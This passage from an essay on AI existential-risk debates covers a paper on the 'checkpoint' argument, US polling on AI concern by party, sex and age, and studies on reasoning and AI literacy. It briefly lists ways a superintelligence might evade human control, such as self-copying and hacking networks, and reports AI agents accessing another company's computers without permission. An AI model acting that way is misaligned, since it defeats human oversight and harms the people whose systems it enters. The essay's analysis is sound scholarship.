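Torben Swoboda and six co-authors took the opposite approach in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They had found plenty of scepticism about extinction in interviews and opinion pieces but little careful academic treatment of it, so they rewrote three popular arguments as premises and conclusions, without claiming that any particular critic held them in that form. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Another is that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so we should work on those and needn't study AI takeovers. Swoboda and his colleagues reply that careful people working separately might create a danger together. If a defender counts that as a human failing too, then every technological disaster counts as one, and the argument no longer helps us decide what to work on.

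The remaining argument, about checkpoints, runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after events had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include people deciding to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
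4. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. Others argue that a superintelligence would want to keep us alive because it would need us for electricity and chips, as we need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to destroy them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from malicious people using AI. His change of mind is a reason to look for a flaw in his earlier argument, but it doesn't make that argument any worse.

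Swoboda and his co-authors argue against the third premise. Once a superintelligence exists, they say, most of the checkpoints may fail, because by definition it would be far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks without anyone granting it access, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. The checkpoint before it exists is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

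Co-author Risto Uuk works for that institute. By Goldman's fourth criterion, this is a reason to read the paper carefully, and readers can do so because its premises are in the text.

The weakest part of their reply is the appeal to definition. Calling a machine superintelligent doesn't settle whether it could hide its plans from everyone or do without human help, as Maciej Cegłowski's example of Stephen Hawking and the cat suggests. The reply also works best if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one step. If abilities grow gradually, weaker systems will probably make failed attempts first, which would give people warning. Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's agents got into another company's computers without permission, so people don't always decide what an AI can reach. But investigators worked out what had happened, and Anthropic later delayed training a model for safety reasons,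 so companies can notice trouble and slow down.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that people can prevent the disaster. Whether people will prevent it depends partly on whether they believe the danger is real. Pinker's advice not to build the machine is sound, but it helps only if people follow it, and a company that has learned to regard the danger as science fiction is unlikely to do so.

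## Do sex, age, education and party predict concern among the public?

Opinion polls should show whether fear of AI is found mainly among comfortable men, and whether dismissal of AI is found mainly on the left. Pollsters in the United States have asked about AI often enough since 2021 to compare men with women, the young with the old, and Democrats with Republicans. Most of their questions measure various kinds of worry rather than belief in what AI can do, and only a few are about extinction.

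### How the parties changed places

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the share who were more concerned. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
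| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Worry about AI jumped in both parties between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 points among Democrats. In 2021, 21% of Democrats were mainly excited about AI, but few people in either party are now.

Most of the change since 2023 came from the ends of the political spectrum. The share who were more concerned rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it barely changed among moderates in both parties. All of these groups lived through the same three years of new models and AI news, so if people had been reacting only to the technology, moderates' views should have changed too, and liberals and conservatives should have moved in the same direction.

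Expectations about work also changed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats said so.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports another reversal, in trust in the government to regulate AI. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so many respondents were probably judging the president as much as the policy. In 2024, about 60% of each party lacked confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026 the share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

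### Why some polls show a gap and others don't

By autumn 2026, some of the gaps between the parties were large. In a late September poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked adults to rate various dangers, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

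Other polls show almost no gap, or the opposite one, and their dates explain several of these results. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters were worried about the danger to humanity. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, taken two months later for a think tank that favours caution about AI. In that poll, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

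By 2025 the parties were about equally concerned, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats telling Pew Research Center (2025) that they were more concerned than excited. That October, Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans and found that political views did not predict overall concern. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not been politicised, but added "Yet." That caution was wise, because the survey took place at about the time the more concerned party was becoming the less concerned one. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which also interviewed people in October for a national survey, likewise concluded that AI was not a polarised issue.

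Differences between questions explain much of the rest. The table below compares answers from June to October 2026.

| Opinion | Reported by | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | The Pulse of NH | 68% | 55% | 13 |
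| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast | Pointer | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The gap is widest on inequality and regulation, which the parties disagreed about long before chatbots existed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that in an Associated Press poll from September 2026, about two thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, another issue that already divided the parties. But about 60% supported limits on new data centres regardless of party, perhaps because a data centre can raise anyone's electricity bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too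 fast, poll finds* also reports that most people in both parties think it is important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The same poll can also suggest agreement or division between the parties, depending on how journalists group the answers. When Politico polled 2,064 adults in mid-September, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of those who had voted for the left said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) took this as a sign that both sides share the same fear. But 26% of the left and 17% of the right chose the next answer down, a "significant" risk. In total, 72% of the left and 61% of the right saw at least a moderate risk.

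Even questions that look identical may not be comparable. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as the 64% in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so the similar overall figures don't show that the summer's alarming news changed nothing.

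Even the large gaps leave most of the disagreement unexplained. If two parties are the same size, the share of variance that party explains is the square of half the gap, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two parties' shares. For extinction this is

0.08² / (0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 0.03,

or 3%. Party explains about half a percent of the variance on Pew's question about concern, 5% on whether AI is developing too fast, and 9% on inequality. So anyone who guesses a stranger's view of extinction from their party will do only slightly better than someone who ignores party altogether.

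CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll taken a few days after Politico's, says that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear for their livelihoods might make people more pessimistic about AI overall, but people who were already pessimistic about AI would also be more likely to expect job losses.

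### The theory that conservatives are more sensitive to threats

Before the parties switched positions on AI, Castelo and Ward (2021) proposed an explanation for why conservatives liked it less. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* starts from research suggesting that conservatives react more strongly to threat and uncertainty. If so, they should see more risk in AI and trust it less, but only for tasks where a failure would be serious.

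In one study, 400 people recruited online placed themselves on a scale of social conservatism and said how comfortable they would be relying on AI. Among people of the same age, sex, income and education, those one standard deviation more conservative were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars. More conservative people also thought both uses were riskier. Among people who saw the same risk, conservatism made no clear difference to comfort with either use.

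In a later study, 502 people considered either an AI that drives a car or one that recommends music. As the theory predicts, more conservative participants saw more risk in the driving AI but not in the music AI. The effects were small. In the first study, conservatism alone explained 1% to 4% of the variance in comfort.

A lasting temperament can't by itself explain why conservative Republicans became less worried within three years while liberal Democrats became much more worried. Liberals presumably didn't become more sensitive to threat in that time. Party-switching is also an unlikely explanation, because few voters care enough about AI to change parties over it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

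Temperament may still have a weaker effect, because people who are sensitive to threats can differ about what the threat is. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries such as China, and someone who is afraid of China may want American companies to build AI faster. But if sensitivity to threat can make people want either less AI or more, the theory no longer predicts what conservatives will think.

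Castelo and Ward also asked how comfortable people were with particular machines, which is different from asking whether they were more concerned than excited about AI in general. Conservatives could still be warier of driverless cars while worrying less about AI as a whole. Repeating the 2021 questions would test this.

Castelo and Ward also mention that conservatives may have disliked AI companies more than the technology, an explanation that fits the later polls better. In 2021 the best-known AI developers were companies such as Google and Facebook, which many conservatives considered hostile to them. Pew's figures on trust fit this explanation, since Republicans' distrust of AI companies has fallen and Democrats' has risen.

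Castelo and Ward's attempts to win conservatives over also failed. They gave 200 conservatives one of two short arguments for using AI in healthcare, one appealing to purity, tradition and patriotism and the other to fairness and care. Both produced nearly the same level of support. They suggest that such arguments might work better if they came from trusted conservatives instead of university researchers.

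### Do voters follow their leaders?

That suggestion is about elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other trusted figures about what their side should think. Few voters have time to study AI, so many may adopt the opinion of a politician they trust, or take the opposite view from one they can't stand.

Trump gave the most obvious cue in mid-September 2026, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". That was too late to explain Pew's results, because Pew had finished its interviews on 28 June. Earlier cues could have contributed. For example, Sriram Krishnan was already dismissing the idea of imminent human-level AI in August 2025, while working at the White House.

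Republicans began to worry less between 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Concern among Democrats was 46% in both years and rose by 10 points only after his return. This suggests that Democrats may have been reacting against Trump and the executives around him more than Republicans were following him. The timing is only weak evidence, because AI also became much more capable in those two years, although Republicans could see that too.

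The October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos separates Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement from those who don't. Of the MAGA Republicans, 80% approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 49% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that Republicans take their views on AI from Trump, because people who admire him tend to approve of how he handles most things, whether or not they have thought about AI. The results on data centres are more informative. Trump has strongly supported building them, and 53% of MAGA Republicans agreed, compared with 30% of all adults. Yet 58% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community, so Trump's support evidently persuades fewer people when the building would be nearby.

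The polls don't establish whether Trump's "hoax" remark widened the partisan gap. Politico's poll was under way when he made it. In that poll, 43% of the left and 34% of the right saw at least a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity, a gap of 9 points. A month later, the parties differed by 16 points on whether extinction was a high risk. But the polls offered different answer choices, and Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote instead of by party, so the gap may not have grown.

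Regulation allows a better comparison because two polls included nearly the same question. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, after the remark, the figures in the ABC poll were 80% and 54%. The gap had hardly changed, and most Republicans still wanted more regulation than their president did.

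Elite cues are therefore a plausible explanation for some of the reversal, but these polls can't show how much. An experiment that showed the president's remark to a random half of the participants would be better evidence than more before-and-after polls.

### Women and men

Women worry more about AI than men do, and this difference has been steadier than the one between parties. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 43% of women and 36% of men expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Only 11% of women expect a positive effect, half the share of men who do. Women are also more likely to say AI is advancing too quickly (68% to 58%).

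Lack of contact with AI probably isn't the main reason women are more concerned about it than men. Almost as many women as men now use chatbots (47% and 50%), although men are more likely to use them daily and to say they have heard a lot about AI. Pew also finds this difference in concern among AI experts.

In Castelo and Ward's first study, women rated their comfort with AI about 10 points lower than men did on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers note that women tend to see more risk in general, so part of the gap may have little to do with AI. They also speculate that the difference goes back to prehistoric hunting and childcare, but they did not test this.

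In the Clearer Thinking survey, the quarter-point difference on the 0-to-4 scale was one of only two effects in the regression that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. When Travis M. analyzed each problem separately, being a woman correlated most clearly with worry about inequality and about autonomous weapons. Each correlation was 0.17, so sex explains about 3% of the variance in each worry.

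### The young stop being optimists

Young adults were the least worried age group in 2021, but they no longer are. The share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 65 and over rose from 43% to 59% (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The youngest group included some new people by 2026, since those aged 18 to 22 had been too young for the first survey. These newcomers make up about five twelfths of the group, so if everyone older had kept the same views, nearly 90% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the total to 55%. It is much more likely that many of the older members changed their minds. Neither being young nor being conservative reliably predicted whether people were optimistic about AI or afraid of it.

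Young adults are now the most pessimistic about AI on some questions. In the survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, compared with 32% of those over 65. That 21-point gap is three times as large as the gap between the parties (45% to 38%). In October, 65% of adults under 30 and 53% of those aged 40 and over said AI was bad for society.

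Young people also use AI more. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, according to Pew's February survey. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI use is rising nationally while opinions of AI are getting worse. But heavy users are less pessimistic than other people. In the Annenberg figures, 34% of them expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Something other than greater use must be making young people pessimistic.

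The most likely explanation for young adults' concern is work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs. According to Gallup (2026), young adults have also become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs, how businesses use it and its overall impact. Someone with forty years of work ahead has more to lose than someone who has retired. If so, material interest leads young adults to take AI seriously, whereas it supposedly gave the threatened writers and academics that Kumar and colleagues describe a motive to belittle it.

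Polls don't all agree about age. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a careful approach. In a later Fox News poll, the older group was more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. The December question gave staying ahead of China as the reason for moving quickly, and an older voter may well want that while still being uneasy about how quickly AI is spreading. The subgroups are also small. A poll of 1,000 voters may include only about 150 people under 30, so their figure could easily be off by 8 points.

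### Education, income and religion

The American evidence on education is thin and shows little effect. Education didn't predict concern in the Clearer Thinking survey, and Castelo and Ward found no consistent effect of education or income on comfort with AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI, but this group differs from the average voter in both sex and education, so the figure doesn't show which matters. In Sweden, Fors Connolly and his co-authors found that more educated people were more likely to be optimists than skeptics. Americans may differ from Swedes, or the American surveys may have missed a modest effect.

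In the Fox poll from December 2025, 49% of voters earning at least $50,000 expected AI to widen the income gap, compared with 37% of those earning less. This is weak evidence against Cathy O'Neil's suggestion that comfortable people overlook AI's ordinary harms, because a rich person can expect inequality to grow without minding it. When the question in October 2026 was whether AI brought a high risk of more inequality, however, similar majorities at all income levels said yes.

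Religious people may be somewhat more worried about humanity's future. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, compared with 24% of other Christians. In the Clearer Thinking survey, religiosity had no significant effect on overall concern, but spirituality did, with concern rising 0.12 points for each step on the spirituality scale. These results can be partly reconciled because the survey's regression included both traits, so its figure for religiosity compares people who are equally spiritual. If religious people worry more because they tend to be more spiritual, that effect would appear in the figure for spirituality.

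The same problem affects the results on politics. Travis M. included general, fiscal and social conservatism in one regression, but people who are conservative in one way tend to be conservative in the others, so each measure could explain little that the others didn't. The correlations with single problems are easier to interpret. Conservatism correlated with less concern about inequality (−0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but had no notable correlation with concern about the other 14 problems. Spirituality correlated with more concern about autonomous weapons (0.25), relationships with AI (0.21), superintelligence (0.20) and the possible suffering of AI systems (0.16).

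Most of these correlations are probably real. Travis M. tested twelve traits against sixteen problems and reported only correlations stronger than 0.15. In a sample of this size, chance alone would produce fewer than one that strong, on average, across all 192 comparisons. But the strongest correlation explains only 6% of the variance in concern about a single problem. How much people said they knew about AI did not predict their overall concern, and all twelve traits together explained 8% of its variance.

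### Spokespeople are a poor sample of believers

O'Neil described the people who worry about a singularity as mostly men, and many of the best-known ones are. But in polls, women worry more about AI than men do. Both can be true because the people who speak for a cause are a tiny and unusual fraction of those who agree with it.

Suppose a city has a million women and a million men whose opinions match Pew's national figures on whether AI is advancing too quickly. Suppose also that, among those who think it is, one in 10,000 women and one in 2,000 men become spokespeople. The men's rate might be higher because more men work in computing and know the journalists who cover it.

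| | Women | Men | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 680,000 | 580,000 | 46% |
| Speak for the cause in public | 68 | 290 | 81% |

A visitor who met only the 358 spokespeople, 290 men and 68 women, would conclude that mostly men had this worry, although most of the people who share it are women. The visitor could learn almost nothing about who holds the belief from the spokespeople on television without knowing how much more likely a worried man was than a worried woman to become a spokesperson. Here he was five times as likely. Dividing the 290 men by five gives 58 men for every 68 women, the same ratio as among the believers.

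The fraction who campaign is probably even smaller for extinction. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. That is more than 40 million people, far more than have ever belonged to the movements on Émile Torres's list. But only about 2% of voters both held that belief and named AI among their two most important issues. The other 25% held the belief without naming AI. Some of them may have been thinking of a distant century, doubted that voting would help, or not meant their answer very seriously. Campaigners presumably come mostly from the 2%, so we can learn little about the other 25% from campaigners' wealth, sex or philosophy.

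Readers could make the same mistake by assuming that left-wing voters share the low opinion of AI found in left-wing magazines. Dan Kagan-Kans found the view that AI is only autocomplete in one such magazine after another. But when YouGov (2026) asked Americans in late May how AI's thinking and reasoning compared with that of humans, 43% said it was worse, both overall and among Republicans.

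## Does intelligence or knowledge predict what people believe about AI?

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy attribute doubts about AI risk to mistaken thinking, while Maciej Cegłowski thinks clever people are especially likely to fall for the fear. No published study appears to have tested either claim by comparing people's measured reasoning ability with their beliefs about what AI can do or whether it could cause a catastrophe, so anyone who says that intelligence explains the disagreement, in either direction, is guessing. The pollsters who recorded people's sex, age and party did not test reasoning ability.

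Even a good study couldn't settle that dispute. If people with higher test scores feared AI more, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy could say that those people had understood the argument, while Cegłowski could say that it had fooled them. A negative correlation would count against both views. Deciding between them would still require checking the argument itself.

### The nearest studies

Psychologists distinguish cognitive ability, which is how well people can solve hard problems, from cognitive reflection, which is the tendency to check a quick answer. Tests of reflection use easy puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the correct answer is second.

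*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the missing one, and it used puzzles of this kind. In it, 238 people played an investment game and then read made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers expected more analytical people to find the AI prediction more believable, but people who scored one standard deviation higher on the puzzles rated it only 0.19 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the true effect could plausibly be zero or twice that size. Belief in the paranormal made about twice as much difference, and people who believed the astrological prediction tended to believe the AI one too.

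We can learn little from this about the wider debate, because people were judging whether a program had understood their character. A sensible person could reject a program's description of them and still think that AI will soon do most office work.

Other researchers have come close to testing whether reasoning ability predicts how seriously people take AI. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) combined four reflection puzzles with questions about attitudes towards AI, but people can like AI without thinking it powerful. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 Americans about AI doom in June 2023. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, lists their other measures as personality, loneliness, self-esteem and interest in technology, with no reasoning test. Lonelier and more neurotic people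 were more negative about AI's large-scale impact, and people familiar with technology were more positive.

### What people know about AI

There is more evidence about knowledge, though the results depend heavily on how researchers measure it. The simplest method is to ask people how much they know. In the Clearer Thinking survey, self-rated knowledge did not predict concern about AI. *What concerns people about AI?* by Travis M. reports a rank correlation of −0.06 between the two, and no sign that concern was highest or lowest among people with middling knowledge.

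Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, however. Four of the 403 participants described themselves as world-class experts on AI. At that rate, the United States would have more than two million. People who think they know a lot about AI were about as concerned as everyone else in the survey, but real knowledge could still affect how concerned people are.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. In most of their studies, they measured knowledge using tests with right and wrong answers. They wrote one 25-question test themselves and had chatbots write another with 17 questions. Students with lower scores were more willing to use AI for their assignments, for example, and in another study people with lower scores reported using it more over the previous six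 months. Most people the researchers polled expected those who know more about AI to be keener to use it, and so did all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company.

They think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program can predict which jokes people will laugh at, someone who knows little about AI may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe. Someone who knows more will realise that it can find patterns in jokes without being amused. In the last experiment, the relationship reversed for tasks that didn't seem to need human qualities, and people who knew more about AI were keener.

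In this research, people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. They also thought it less capable, as Kelsey Piper would expect, and were more afraid of its impact on humanity, as the accelerationists would expect. The participants were mostly students and other consumers, so the pattern may not hold among people who know far more. Field found that the AI experts who worried least tended to be the least familiar with basic safety concepts.

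Other studies of particular groups link knowledge with less fear. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a correlation of −0.43 between AI literacy and anxiety about AI among 1,482 nursing students. Literacy therefore accounts for about 19% of the variance in anxiety, far more than party explains on most questions about AI. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, links literacy to negative attitudes only through anxiety. These correlations don't show that teaching people about AI calms them, since anxious people may avoid learning about it. Nurses can also be relaxed about the software on their wards and still think a future superintelligence would be dangerous.

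Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people less likely to believe it can predict their choices. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes. Box A held a dollar, and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. An AI system had supposedly predicted their choice and put the three dollars in Box B only if it expected them to leave Box A. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet over 40% took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% when the contents supposedly depended on chance. Taking only Box B can be reasonable, since someone who trusts the prediction can expect that box to be full only if they leave Box A. People with higher AI literacy were more likely to do so, which suggests that ignorance of AI doesn't explain why people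 treated it as able to foresee their choices, although this result was exploratory.

### The Harvard audience

A survey of the audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk is a small test of whether education or familiarity with the argument predicts fear of extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put common objections to him for about 35. The 89 people who completed questionnaires both before and after the event estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

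Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 students, academics and university staff and the 64 other people, in their first estimates or in how much they changed them. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. Working or studying at a university is also a crude measure of intelligence or knowledge.

Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the argument gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. Afterwards, people who were less familiar with it gave higher estimates. The average rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 among ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answers.

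Perhaps the people who were familiar with the arguments had already taken them into account. But people who had studied the arguments and found them silly probably wouldn't spend an evening hearing them again, so we can't tell from this audience how familiarity affects opinion in general.

### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Psychologists have studied the role of reasoning ability much more thoroughly in older scientific disputes, such as those over climate change, evolution and gun control, than in the debate over AI. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, compared two explanations of these older disputes. The first is that people disagree because many of them lack the knowledge or skill to understand the evidence. The second, identity-protective cognition, is that people use their skill to reach the conclusion their group favours. A person's opinion on gun control has almost no effect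 on the law, but disagreeing with her friends about it could end those friendships, so she may be better off believing what they believe.

If people disagree because they lack skill, able people on opposite sides should agree more than others do, but if people use their skill to protect their standing, able people should agree less. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research programme, reported in 2012 that Americans with greater science literacy and numerical skill were more divided about the risks of climate change. But this might have been because they had read different things, so Kahan and his colleagues then gave people on both sides the same numbers.

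*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* showed people the results of an imaginary test of a skin cream and asked whether the cream helped.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The cream did harm, if anything. Among people who used it, three times as many got better as got worse, compared with five times as many among people who didn't. Participants had to work out this comparison, shown in the last column, for themselves. The cream seems to work at first sight because most users got better and 223 is the biggest number in the table. People with good numerical skills were much more likely to reach the right conclusion.

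Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table showing whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public. In one version, the correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall without the ban, which suited conservatives. In the other, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the correct answer suited liberals. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was wider among those with better numerical skills.

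People who can do the sum can still get it wrong when their first impression matches what they expected, because they don't check it. Suppose the first impression is that the ban worked. A liberal who is good with numbers expected that result, so she stops there. An equally skilled conservative dislikes it, so he looks again, compares the proportions and gets the right answer. People who are bad with numbers get it wrong in either case, because looking again doesn't help them much.

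A made-up example shows how this widens the gap. Suppose everyone rechecks their first impression 80% of the time when it is unwelcome and 40% of the time when it is welcome. Skilled people always find the right answer when they recheck, unskilled people find it a quarter of the time, and nobody finds it without rechecking. Skilled people will then be right 80% of the time when the first impression is unwelcome and 40% when it is welcome, a gap of 40 points. Unskilled people will be right 20% and 10% of the time, a gap of 10 points. Both groups are equally biased about when to recheck, but the bias makes more difference to people who are good at it. Kahan's result could therefore arise even if clever people are no more loyal to their side than anyone else.

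People may recheck evidence that conflicts with their beliefs without being motivated by group loyalty. A cook who reads that a cake needs two cups of salt will reread the recipe because she knows that is too much. Someone who has good reasons to think handgun bans reduce crime might likewise recheck a table that appears to show the opposite, even if none of her friends care about guns.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

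Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the experiment's main result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four papers from 2020 to 2022 that did not find the effect. In one of them, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues changed the topic to migration and also tried to get people to reason more actively. Their failure to find the effect might only mean that migration in Europe differs from guns in America. In 2017, Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied to earlier claims that the result did not replicate.

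In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found that people with better numerical skills were no more politically biased than others. This result is harder to explain away because they used a large, randomly selected sample of Americans instead of relying on volunteers, and designed the study to meet objections to the earlier replications.

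People of every ability may still read evidence in their own side's favour, but the claim that skilled people do it more has failed to replicate. People use that claim to argue that the cleverest critics of AI, or its cleverest prophets, are the most deluded, but it is now too doubtful to support that argument.

### Seventeen disputed claims

Gun control and climate change may also be unusual. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans, 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 claims that a separate group had judged politically divisive. The claims covered vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified food, homeopathy, climate change and evolution. Participants also answered questions about basic scientific facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and completed three measures of what the researchers call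 cognitive sophistication: reflection puzzles, a questionnaire on willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes, and a test of whether people find randomly generated nonsense profound.

If intelligent people mainly defend their own side, sophistication should push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. The table shows some of the correlations between sophistication and agreement with the scientifically accepted position in the larger sample.

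| Claim | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The Big Bang | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Safety of vaccines | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Safety of nuclear power | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three rows are the only three of the 17 that fit Kahan's prediction, and none of them fit it in the smaller sample. Across both parties and both samples, sophistication was associated with the scientific position in 40 of 68 cases, made no clear difference in 22, and was associated with the opposite position in 6.

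Basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor. Its correlation with overall acceptance of science was 0.36 in one sample and 0.37 in the other, so it explained about 13% of the variance, while political ideology explained about 2%. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of politics, because the researchers included some claims they expected liberals to accept and others they expected conservatives to accept, so political effects partly cancel out in the total. On the four claims they expected liberals to accept, ideology had a much stronger correlation than knowledge in the smaller sample (−0.46 against 0.18).

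Pennycook and colleagues also tried to make people more partisan. In their last experiment, 911 people rated arguments about climate change, and about half were first told to view the information "through a political lens". Without that instruction, more reflective people were more divided than less reflective people, as Kahan found in 2012. The instruction made less reflective people more divided and more reflective people less divided. Using a model, the researchers estimated that among people who got every puzzle wrong, it raised the average gap between agreement with their own side's arguments and with the other side's from about 6 to 16 points out of 100. Among people who got every puzzle right, the gap fell from about 38 to 21.

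If political motives had divided the reflective people, strengthening those motives should have divided them further. They may have been divided instead because they started with more information about climate change, much of it from their own side. Kahan could reply that an explicit instruction to think politically works as a warning, which ordinary political pressure doesn't provide, and that clever people are better at heeding it.

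### Knowing who the enemy is

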